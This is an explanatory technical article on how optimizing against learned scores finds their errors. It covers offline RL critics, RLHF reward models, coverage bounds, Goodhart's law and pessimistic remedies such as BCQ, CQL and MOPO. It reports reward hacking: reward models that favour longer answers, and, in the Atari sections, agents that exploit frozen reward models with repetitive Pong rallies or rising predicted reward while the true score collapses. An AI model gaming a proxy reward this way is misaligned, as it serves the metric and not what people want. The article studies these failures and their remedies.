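# Offline extrapolation error as a model of optimizing against learned proxies

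## Learned scores, the data behind them, and why optimization finds their errors

Many machine-learning systems are optimized to raise a score that is itself learned. A robot controller, for example, picks the movement with the highest predicted payoff, and developers adjust a chatbot until its answers score well with a network that predicts human approval. These predictions are learned from data and can be badly wrong on inputs unlike that data, which researchers call extrapolation error. The error may hardly matter in ordinary use, but it matters under optimization because an optimizer compares many options and keeps the one with the highest score, and an option can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated.

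Offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents from recorded data alone, has long had this problem. Several researchers now think language models run into it too when developers optimize them against a learned measure of answer quality. If so, remedies from one field should work in the other.

### Policies, critics and reward models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy, π, chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). Since an action can affect rewards much later, the agent also uses a critic to estimate the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the usual notation for this estimate, Q(s,a).

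An agent that can act corrects its critic by trying overrated actions and lowering its estimates when the rewards turn out low. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't do this because it learns only from a fixed dataset that another policy recorded. The support of the data is the set of actions to which that policy gave a non-negligible probability. Recorded rewards constrain the critic's estimates for actions inside the support. A neural network also returns estimates for actions outside it, but those depend on how the network happens to extrapolate from the data.

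In an experiment in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), researchers trained a critic only on the state–action pairs in a dataset, then let a policy pick the actions the critic scored highest. The recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the policy's choices were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, beyond any data. The policy will choose an action at the edge if the critic's values keep rising along even one dimension of the action.

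For a language model, the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole answer y, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people have written. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model r̂(x,y) on those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model at the start of this last stage. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the new model's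 probabilities and those of the reference policy.

The reward model normally rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is an estimate from a finite set of comparisons, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a score that an optimizer maximizes in place of what people care about, so critics and reward models are both proxies.

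### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,010 actions. Ten are familiar and worth 1 each, and the agent's estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other thousand are unfamiliar and worth 0 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. All errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so each estimate, taken individually, is unbiased.

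The agent then chooses the action with the highest estimate. The largest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the best familiar estimate at about 1.15. The largest of a thousand lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unfamiliar estimate is about 3.24. The agent therefore picks a worthless action, which it estimates at more than three times what any action can deliver. It is almost certain to make this mistake, because it would pick a familiar action only if all thousand unfamiliar estimates stayed below about 1.15.

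Suppose instead that the agent subtracts three standard deviations from every estimate before comparing them. The best familiar action then scores about 0.85 and the best unfamiliar one about 0.24, so the agent now chooses the familiar action. This uncertainty penalty is one way to implement pessimism, which means optimizing a lower bound on the score instead of the score itself. Liu and colleagues give a version for reward models that replaces r̂ with r̂ − λs, where s measures the reward's uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution.

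Even with the deduction, an unfamiliar action ranks first about 6% of the time. With a million unfamiliar actions instead of a thousand, the highest estimate among them would be near 4.86, or 1.86 after the deduction, and the agent would choose wrongly again. A longer search can therefore need a larger penalty. The example also assumes the agent knows the correct standard deviations. A real system has to estimate them, and they matter most for the actions on which it has the least data.

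### How far accuracy on the data carries over

Familiarity is binary in the example but a matter of degree for language models, because the reference policy gives nearly every answer some small probability. A short derivation bounds the error using how much more probability the optimized policy gives an answer than the reference policy did.

Fix a prompt. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward model, and let ε² be the average of (r̂ − r)² over answers drawn from the reference policy. A test on held-out answers from the reference estimates this quantity. Write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which the new policy π has raised or lowered the probability of answer y. The average error under π is then a weighted average under the reference:

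E_π |r̂ − r| = E_ref [ w · |r̂ − r| ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_ref [ w · |r̂ − r| ] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] · ε² )

One factor of w in E_ref[w²] converts the reference average back into an average under π, so E_ref[w²] = E_π[w]. This is the coverage coefficient C, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over answers drawn from π. Hence:

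E_π |r̂ − r| ≤ √( C · ε² )

When π equals the reference, C is 1 and the bound is the root-mean-square error on the test. C grows as π puts more probability on answers that are rare under the reference. If π sometimes gives an answer that the reference never gives, C is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1. If the optimized policy always gives one answer, and the reference gave that answer with probability 1/25, then C is 25 and the average error is at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the reference probability was 1/10,000, then C is 10,000 and the bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is uninformative on a reward scale from 0 to 1 because the error can't exceed 1. An answer that deserves 0 but scores 1, and appears once in 10,000 draws, adds only 0.0001 to a mean squared error of 0.01. It therefore has little effect on the held-out test result,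 but an optimizer that finds it will return it every time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this inequality that bounds the error in reward differences for reward models learned from preferences. They also describe a case where more careful fitting would not help. In an example with 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 1/2, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/200, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. All other answers are worth 0. About 13% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data. A reward function that swaps their values then fits the comparisons exactly as well as the true one, and an optimizer that relies on it gives up the safe answer for a worthless one.

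*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the coverage coefficient as an "amplification factor" for reward error. This is fair for the worst case, but an upper bound does not show that the error actually grows. A reward model may happen to judge rare answers well, but theory rules out relying on that. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model, there is a case where some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C beats the method by at least √(C · ε²)/4. With C = 25 and an error ε of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.125.

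### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Both the selection example and the coverage bound fall under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. Causal Goodhart involves interventions that change the relationship between the measure and the goal, and adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. The other two mechanisms require only selection on a proxy.

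Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting among noisy estimates. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts by height alone and gets good players on average, but seldom the best ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of the effect. If goal and noise are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected true value is the proxy score times Var(goal)/(Var(goal) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. Raising the proxy score therefore always raises the expected true value, but only by half as much.

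Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range where the relation between proxy and goal was observed, and the relation fails there. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The learned relation may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the world may behave differently outside that range, as when an anemometer reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and an optimizer keeps lengthening answers after length has stopped helping. They had seen models do this in other experiments. In extremal Goodhart, the true value can fall while the proxy keeps rising, a stage known as over-optimization.

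Regressional and extremal Goodhart have different remedies. Someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for regressional Goodhart by shrinking each estimate towards the average. Reducing extremal Goodhart requires collecting data from the new region or staying out of it. Gao and colleagues therefore predict that gathering fresh human feedback as the policy changes will reduce the extremal part of the damage but not the regressional part.

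The two are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The reassuring formula holds for normal noise, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so selection alone does harm. The example with 1,010 actions is also a borderline case. Its errors are pure noise, yet an agent that used to keep to familiar actions falls from a true value of 1 to 0 once it follows its estimates, because the noise is largest where the actions are worth least. The taxonomy itself has also drawn objections. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that it does not fully formalize the problem, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the original law had anything to do with regressional effects. The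 useful distinction here is between a proxy that only overestimates the true value and one that favors worse actions.

### The comparison

Offline reinforcement learning and RLHF share a structure, and the parts correspond as follows.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Language model under RLHF |
|---|---|
| State s and action a | Prompt x and answer y |
| Critic Q(s,a) | Reward model r̂(x,y) |
| Fixed dataset of recorded actions | Preference data: pairs of answers with human choices |
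| Policy that recorded the dataset | Reference policy that wrote the answers |
| Unseen action with too high a value | Atypical answer with too high a reward |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues explicitly equate what language-model researchers call over-optimization with distribution shift, which offline reinforcement learning researchers have long addressed with pessimism. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise traces over-optimization to the gap between the model under training and the earlier model whose outputs trained the reward model. It shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data.

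Unlike a reward model of the kind described here, which learns directly from human choices, a critic usually learns by bootstrapping. Its training targets include its own estimate for the next step, so its errors can compound.

Extrapolation is also only one way a reward model can mislead. In the comments on leogao's forum post about the scaling-laws paper, a co-author of the paper distinguished three gaps: the reward model is less valid away from its training distribution, it captures the data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people really want. The comparison with offline learning applies mainly to the first. If the comparison is right, the harm should grow as a policy moves into regions with little data, and keeping the policy near the data or discounting uncertain scores should reduce it. Neither measure can do much about answers that are common in the data and that people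 wrongly approved.

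## A robot controller trained from fixed data, and three remedies

Simulated robots are useful for studying extrapolation error because researchers can run a trained policy and measure the reward it actually earns. One standard test is Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward without falling. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained Hopper controllers from fixed data and coined the term "extrapolation error."

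Fujimoto and colleagues used an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It trains a critic alongside a second network, the policy, which learns to output the action the critic scores highest. DDPG is "off-policy", meaning it can in principle learn from actions another policy chose. To test this, they compared two agents that both ran DDPG. A behavioural agent acted in the simulator and recorded what happened, and an offline agent learned from those records without ever acting.

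They repeated the comparison with three datasets. For the "final buffer" dataset, the behavioural agent trained for a million time steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, so the records covered a wide variety of situations, and the offline agent learned from all of them afterwards. For the "concurrent" dataset, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps from the same growing store of records. For the "imitation" dataset, a fully trained expert recorded a million steps of good hopping.

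The offline agent did much worse than the behavioural agent every time. The concurrent result is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, yet a large gap remained in every trial. The behavioural agent's value estimates stayed stable while the offline agent's diverged. When trained on expert data, the offline agent soon switched to actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn.

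### How one overvalued action spreads

The critic learns from single recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), in which action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. For each step, the algorithm computes a target and moves Q(s,a) towards it:

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the bootstrapping step, which uses the critic's own estimate in place of all future reward. The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but the policy supplies the next action π(s′), which the dataset may not contain for that state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training can therefore evaluate the critic on unrecorded actions, but never on unrecorded states.

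Suppose every hop earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the robot passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃. In s₃ the recorded action is worth 10, which the critic estimates correctly. An unrecorded lunge from s₃ would make the robot fall and is worth 0, but the critic extrapolates a value of 50 for it.

1. The policy picks the lunge in s₃, because 50 is more than 10.
2. The target for the recorded action in s₂ becomes 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the robot carried on as recorded, the right figure would be 10.9.
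3. The target for the recorded action in s₁ becomes 1 + 0.99 × 50.5, or about 51, when it should be 11.8.

The lunge has now corrupted the estimates for actions in the data. The error of 40 shrinks by only 1% per step, so it is still about 15 a hundred steps earlier.

This explains how errors spread, but for them to grow without limit, they also have to feed back into later estimates. A neural network uses the same parameters for all actions, so raising its estimates for recorded actions tends to raise its estimates for unrecorded ones too. Suppose the policy always finds an unrecorded action that the critic rates 10% above the recorded one. Each round of updates then replaces the estimate Q with 1 + 0.99 × 1.1 × Q. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches about 57,000 after a hundred rounds, although no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

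An online agent would try the lunge and fall, which would bring down the estimates in all three states. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help an online agent by leading it to try actions it knows little about. An offline agent never gets a record of the lunge, so no target corrects the estimate of 50. Giving more weight to the records that best match the current policy doesn't solve the problem, because the data has no record of the lunge to weight.

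A policy can be drawn away from the data even without the feedback loop. In the 2025 experiment described earlier, policies chose actions near the edge of the permitted range even though the critic had bootstrapped only from next actions in the records. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* attributes the extreme actions to the way common networks extrapolate. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a straight line, become almost linear outside their training data, so values that are rising where the data ends keep rising. Layer normalization, a standard technique that rescales a network's internal signals and limits how large its outputs can get, barely helped. On one Hopper dataset, it reduced the average size of the chosen actions only from 95% to 94% of the maximum.

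### Constraining the policy to recorded actions

One remedy is to forbid unrecorded actions. When the number of states and actions is small, this takes one change to the update rule. The best next action is now the best among those that the dataset B contains for that state:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ), with the maximum over a′ such that (s′,a′) is in B

Here α is the learning rate. In the example, the maximum in s₃ would be 10, and the lunge's value would never be used in a target. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, extrapolation error is zero exactly when the policy uses only recorded state–action pairs. The constrained rule then finds the best policy that the records allow, provided the dataset also includes what happened after each recorded step. From any recorded state,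 that policy does at least as well as the one that gathered the data. It can do better by joining the good part of one recorded run to the good part of another. The guarantee is weaker in a random environment, because a small number of records may not reflect how often each outcome occurs.

This rule can't work as it stands for a robot whose joint torques vary continuously, since exactly the same action almost never occurs twice. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) therefore approximates it with a generative model G, a network trained to produce actions like those in the data for a given state. To choose an action, BCQ samples n candidates from G, lets a small perturbation network ξ adjust each one by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest score:

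π(s) = argmax of Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ)) over i = 1, …, n, where aᵢ ~ G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ

The settings n and Φ determine how far the policy can depart from the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data. With a very large n and a Φ that spans the whole range of actions, it becomes ordinary Q-learning, and extrapolation error returns. With Φ = 0 and n above 1, it is the best-of-N sampling used with language models, with a critic in place of the reward model.

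BCQ also makes its targets more cautious by training two critics and combining their estimates for each candidate, with weight λ on the lower estimate and 1 − λ on the higher one. The critics tend to disagree where data is scarce, so a large λ lowers the targets there and steers the policy towards familiar states.

On the three Hopper datasets, BCQ matched or beat the behavioural agent, and its value estimates stayed stable. Only simple imitation did better than BCQ, and only on the expert's data. Fujimoto and colleagues then trained BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert, so its critic had helped it pick out the good actions rather than merely copy the data.

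However, the constraint depends on how well the generative model fits the data. Kumar and colleagues argue that the model is hardest to fit when several policies produced the data. They also note that constraining the policy does not correct the critic's errors on unrecorded actions.

### Training the critic to be pessimistic

Kumar and colleagues instead change the critic. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lets the policy choose any action but trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. In its main form, the critic minimizes

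α · E_s [ log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − E_{a~data} Q(s,a) ] + ½ · E [ (Q(s,a) − y)² ]

The last term is the usual squared distance from the Bellman target y. In the first term, log Σ exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it pushes down the highest current estimates. The part with the minus sign pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. The weight α, no longer a learning rate, sets the strength of the pessimism.

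Suppose a state has one recorded action with an estimate of 10 and two unrecorded actions with estimates of 12 and 5. The smooth maximum puts 88% of its weight on the action at 12, 12% on the recorded action and almost none on the action at 5. The first term pushes the overrated action's estimate down with a force of 0.88α, pushes the recorded action's estimate up with the same force, and hardly affects the action at 5. The downward push stops once the overrated action's estimate is no longer high compared with the others, so CQL is less drastic than a rule that lowers the estimate of every unrecorded action.

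Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the critic's average estimate for the current policy is a lower bound on the policy's true value. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high, especially for common ones. The proof covers small tables of states and actions, linear critics and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

They also show that a closely related version of CQL amounts to maximizing the return estimated from the data minus a penalty. For each state, the penalty is proportional to

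Σ_a π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1 )

This is the coverage coefficient minus 1, where the reference is the policy that gathered the data. CQL therefore penalizes the policy for the same quantity that limits how far a learned score's accuracy carries over from its data.

Kumar and colleagues checked the lower bound in practice by comparing each critic's prediction with the return its policy earned. They used three Hopper datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded robot data. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43. They also tested a common safeguard, which trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate. With two critics, the predictions were too high by 3.7 million on one dataset and by 26 trillion on another. With twenty, they were still too high by 2,470 to 885,000. BEAR, which constrains the policy to the support of the data, overestimated by 4 on one dataset and by 1,399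 on another.

CQL also often scored much higher. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On a Hopper dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5, while BEAR and simple imitation each scored 10.1. On medium-sized mazes, where a four-legged robot has to join parts of different recorded routes, CQL scored 54 to 61 and imitation scored 0.

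Others have since applied the idea elsewhere, for example in conservative objective models for design problems. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* adapts it to linear extrapolation by training the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. No robot can perform such actions, but training on them makes the critic's value estimates tend to slope downwards where the data ends.

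### Subtracting uncertainty, and what this guarantees

The third remedy estimates values as usual, then subtracts a measure of how wrong each estimate might be. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse a general version in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. Their algorithm starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a), and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its Γ.

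When an agent makes only one choice, the guarantee takes one line to prove. Let Q be the true value, Q̂ the estimate, â the action with the highest Q̂ − Γ, and a any other action. Then:

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2Γ(a)

The first and last inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than Γ, and the middle one holds because â has the highest penalized score. The agent therefore does at most 2Γ(a) worse than it would have with a. This bound depends only on the uncertainty of a, not on that of the chosen action or any other.

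For an agent that maximizes Q̂ without a penalty, the same reasoning guarantees only Q(â) ≥ Q(a) − Γ(a) − Γ(â), and the action it chooses may well be the one with the largest Γ. If a familiar action has a Γ of 0.3 and the worst unfamiliar one has a Γ of 3, the pessimistic agent loses at most 0.6 relative to the familiar action, while the agent without a penalty could lose 3.3. These guarantees require Γ to bound the error for all actions at once, which is why a penalty of three standard deviations sometimes failed in the earlier example with a thousand unfamiliar actions.

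For a task with H steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the total loss relative to the best policy π* is at most

2 · Σ_h E_{π*} [ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

The average runs over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Data about anything else doesn't matter, and the proof doesn't assume that the dataset covers everything. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this a move from all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require data that covers every policy the algorithm might consider, and sometimes no dataset can do that well. If each of 20 steps offers two choices and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are over a million paths, and any dataset must cover some of them poorly. A pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if it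 covers the rest poorly.

Pessimism can't remove all of the loss. Jin and colleagues call the remaining part intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how little information the data contains about the best policy's path. For problems with a linear structure, they prove that no method can improve on pessimism in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem and the number of steps. If every state–action pair has its own parameter, their penalty for a pair that occurs N times in the data is β/√(N + 1), where β is a constant, so halving the penalty takes about four times as much data.

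For neural networks, nobody has a penalty that provably satisfies the condition, so practitioners use substitutes. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) train two critics and take their mean minus β times half the gap between them. They set β to 1, which makes the result equal to the lower of the two estimates. Kumar and colleagues found that this lower estimate could be trillions too high when nothing else restrained the policy. Two networks trained on the same data can both extrapolate upwards, and then the gap between them is a poor guide to their error. Zhang and colleagues add the pessimistic estimate to methods that already keep the policy near the data, and report that it improves them.

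*Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which applies pessimism to rules for choosing a patient's successive treatments, warns that performance depends heavily on how tight the uncertainty estimate is. If the penalty is too small, the rule can still choose actions whose value is overestimated. A penalty that is far too large still meets the theorem's conditions, but the resulting guarantee is too loose to be useful.

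### A penalty inside a learned simulator

So far the penalty has applied to a critic. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply it to a learned model of the robot's environment. They train several networks to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. A policy then practises in this learned simulator, on short runs that start from recorded states. Left to itself, the policy would seek out places where the simulator is wrong in its favour, so MOPO reduces the reward there:

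r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts for the outcome. If u bounded the simulator's error, then for any other policy π, the learned policy's true return would be at least π's true return minus 2λ times the total u that π accumulates in the simulator. This guarantee has the same form as the previous one, including the factor of 2.

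MOPO can leave the data when the gain seems worth the risk. Yu and colleagues tested this on a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. They took records of it learning to run and changed the rewards so that it had to jump. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO earned 4,017, while BEAR earned 17 and the best of the methods that keep the policy near the data earned 1,070. On a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle to the direction in the data. MOPO earned 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 2,333 for the best competing method. Without the penalty, the same approach earned only 14 on this task.

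Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their u comes with no guarantee. Each network estimates its own spread, so the penalty is small when a network is wrong but estimates a small spread. They therefore set λ by hand, and recommend a larger value if u understates the true error and a smaller one if u overstates it.

### What poor data costs

The D4RL scores for Hopper show how the methods perform on different datasets. "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, and "mixed" data comes from everything an agent recorded while it was learning. "Medium-expert" data combines expert runs with weaker ones. The MOPO scores come from Yu and colleagues, and the others come from Kumar and colleagues. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm with no protection against extrapolation error.

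| Hopper dataset | SAC | Imitation | BEAR | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 | 28.0 |
| Mixed | 3.5 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| Medium-expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 | 23.7 |

With random data, none of the remedies makes much difference. This is consistent with the theory, because the theory guarantees good results only relative to policies the data covers, and random movements include little good hopping.

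An unprotected agent such as SAC can do better with random data than with expert data. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored 30.5 from random data and −1.9 from expert data. CQL and MOPO both scored 35.4 from random data. Narrow data seems to hurt an unprotected agent more than bad data does, because an expert's records contain almost nothing about what happens when the robot acts differently.

A support constraint only lets the policy recombine recorded actions, so the policy can't find a good action in a state where none was recorded. The constraint also fails if the model of the recorded behaviour is poor. For example, BEAR scored 4.0 on the medium-expert data, while imitation scored 111.9 on the same records, which shows that they contained good behaviour to copy.

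CQL's drawback is excessive caution. With less data, α has to be larger for the lower bound to hold, and a larger α keeps the policy closer to imitation. On one dataset for a simulated robotic hand that handles a pen, CQL scored 39.2 and plain imitation scored 56.9. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) still treats overly pessimistic estimates as a problem to solve. Its critic learns from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that gathered the data.

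MOPO does badly when the data is too narrow to train the simulator well. On the medium-expert data it scored 23.7, far below imitation. The version without a penalty averaged 56.0, so the penalty may have lowered the score, though results without it varied widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise observes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

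Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the coverage coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions. For poorly covered data, Steier advises estimating a range for how well a new policy might perform and not deploying it until more data is available.

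## Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model

In the Hopper experiments, the recorded rewards were correct, but the critic misjudged actions missing from the dataset. In two early Atari experiments, by contrast, the agent could play as much as it needed, but its rewards came from a learned model, which could be wrong. Atari games suit such experiments because researchers can hide the game's score from the agent and later use it to check whether a high predicted reward meant good play.

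### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily write a reward function for. An agent plays while people compare pairs of one-to-two-second clips of its play. A reward model learns from these comparisons as they come in, and the agent learns from the model's predicted rewards. The model predicts each choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the sum of the predicted rewards r̂ over a clip's steps as the clip's reward. Its training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all comparisons of −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

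The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons per game. The first 500 showed an untrained agent, and the rest arrived during training at a falling rate, which had halved after 5 million frames. This schedule balanced the need for a usable reward model early against the need to keep it up to date as the agent reached new situations.

To find out whether the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. A program generated the labels from the true score, so they were correct. The reward model still captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized it behaved oddly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A likely reason is that a beginner at Pong loses far more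 points than it wins, so the early clips contained many examples of losing points and few of scoring them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

### Freezing reward models that had worked

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a harder test on reward models that had already trained good agents. The agents played nine games. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded play, then learned from a reward model for 50 million steps. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 before the main training and 6,300 during it. The labeling rate fell from about 50 labels per 100,000 steps at the start to about 5 at the end. Each label compared two 25-step clips, so the labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did. In most runs a program again supplied the labels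 by choosing the clip with the better true reward.

After every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. At the end, they froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing model, even though having the finished reward model from the first step should have made training easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, as the predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed.

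These reward models had looked sound when Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted against true reward for play by the successful agents. In most games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the two agreed reasonably well when the labels came from the program. They agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, which suggests one way an agent could exploit the model. If the model gives reward slightly too early, an agent could repeat the moments before a scoring event and never complete it. Comparisons also provide little information about the size of rewards, because a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100.

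### An accurate critic of an inaccurate reward

The agents of Ibarz and colleagues learned by Q-learning, so their critics bootstrapped as the Hopper critics did. Leaving aside some refinements, the target for an action was

y = r̂ + γ max Q(s′,a′)

In the offline Hopper experiments, the reward in the Q-learning target was reliable, but the estimated value of the next state was not. An Atari agent, like any online agent, corrects its value estimates by playing, but it can't correct the reward model r̂ this way because it never sees the game's score.

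Suppose a character can stand in a corner where the true reward is 0 but a frozen reward model predicts 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, standing there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in predicted reward. The critic will learn this value, which is correct for the predicted reward, and further visits will confirm it. More experience only makes the agent better at finding and exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

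The damage therefore differs from Hopper's. With a frozen reward model, bootstrapping carries an error back to earlier steps, but the error doesn't amplify itself, and no estimate needs to rise into the trillions. The agent's value estimates can look normal while its score falls.

### How new labels closed the loopholes

When labelling continues during training, the annotator sees clips drawn at random from the agent's latest play. If an exploit takes up 20% of that play, 32% of the pairs contain one exploiting clip and one ordinary clip. If it takes up 0.1%, only 0.2% of pairs do. So labels on an exploit become common at about the time the exploit starts to matter. Ibarz and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to fool it.

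Such labels also have a strong effect. Suppose the reward model scores an exploiting clip 3 points above an ordinary one, which means it predicts a 95% chance that the annotator will prefer the exploiting clip. If the annotator prefers the ordinary one, the loss pushes the two scores together with a gradient of magnitude 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a pair that the model had ranked correctly by the same margin. Both teams reduced this effect by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption roughly halves the gradient in this example, so a large scoring error may take several labels to correct.

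The correction also applies to past play. Ibarz and colleagues' agents stored up to a million steps of play without rewards, and computed the rewards from the current reward model each time they learned from a stored step. Once the model had learned to give a bad behaviour low reward, the agent stopped learning to repeat that behaviour from old records.

This resembles the way an online agent corrects its critic by trying an overrated action. In both cases, the optimizer's own choices show where the learned estimate is wrong. But an online agent automatically gets a true reward at every step, whereas here someone has to judge the behaviour, so the correction takes time. Human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, or once per 1.2 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score dip while predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found lasting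 exploitation only with frozen reward models.

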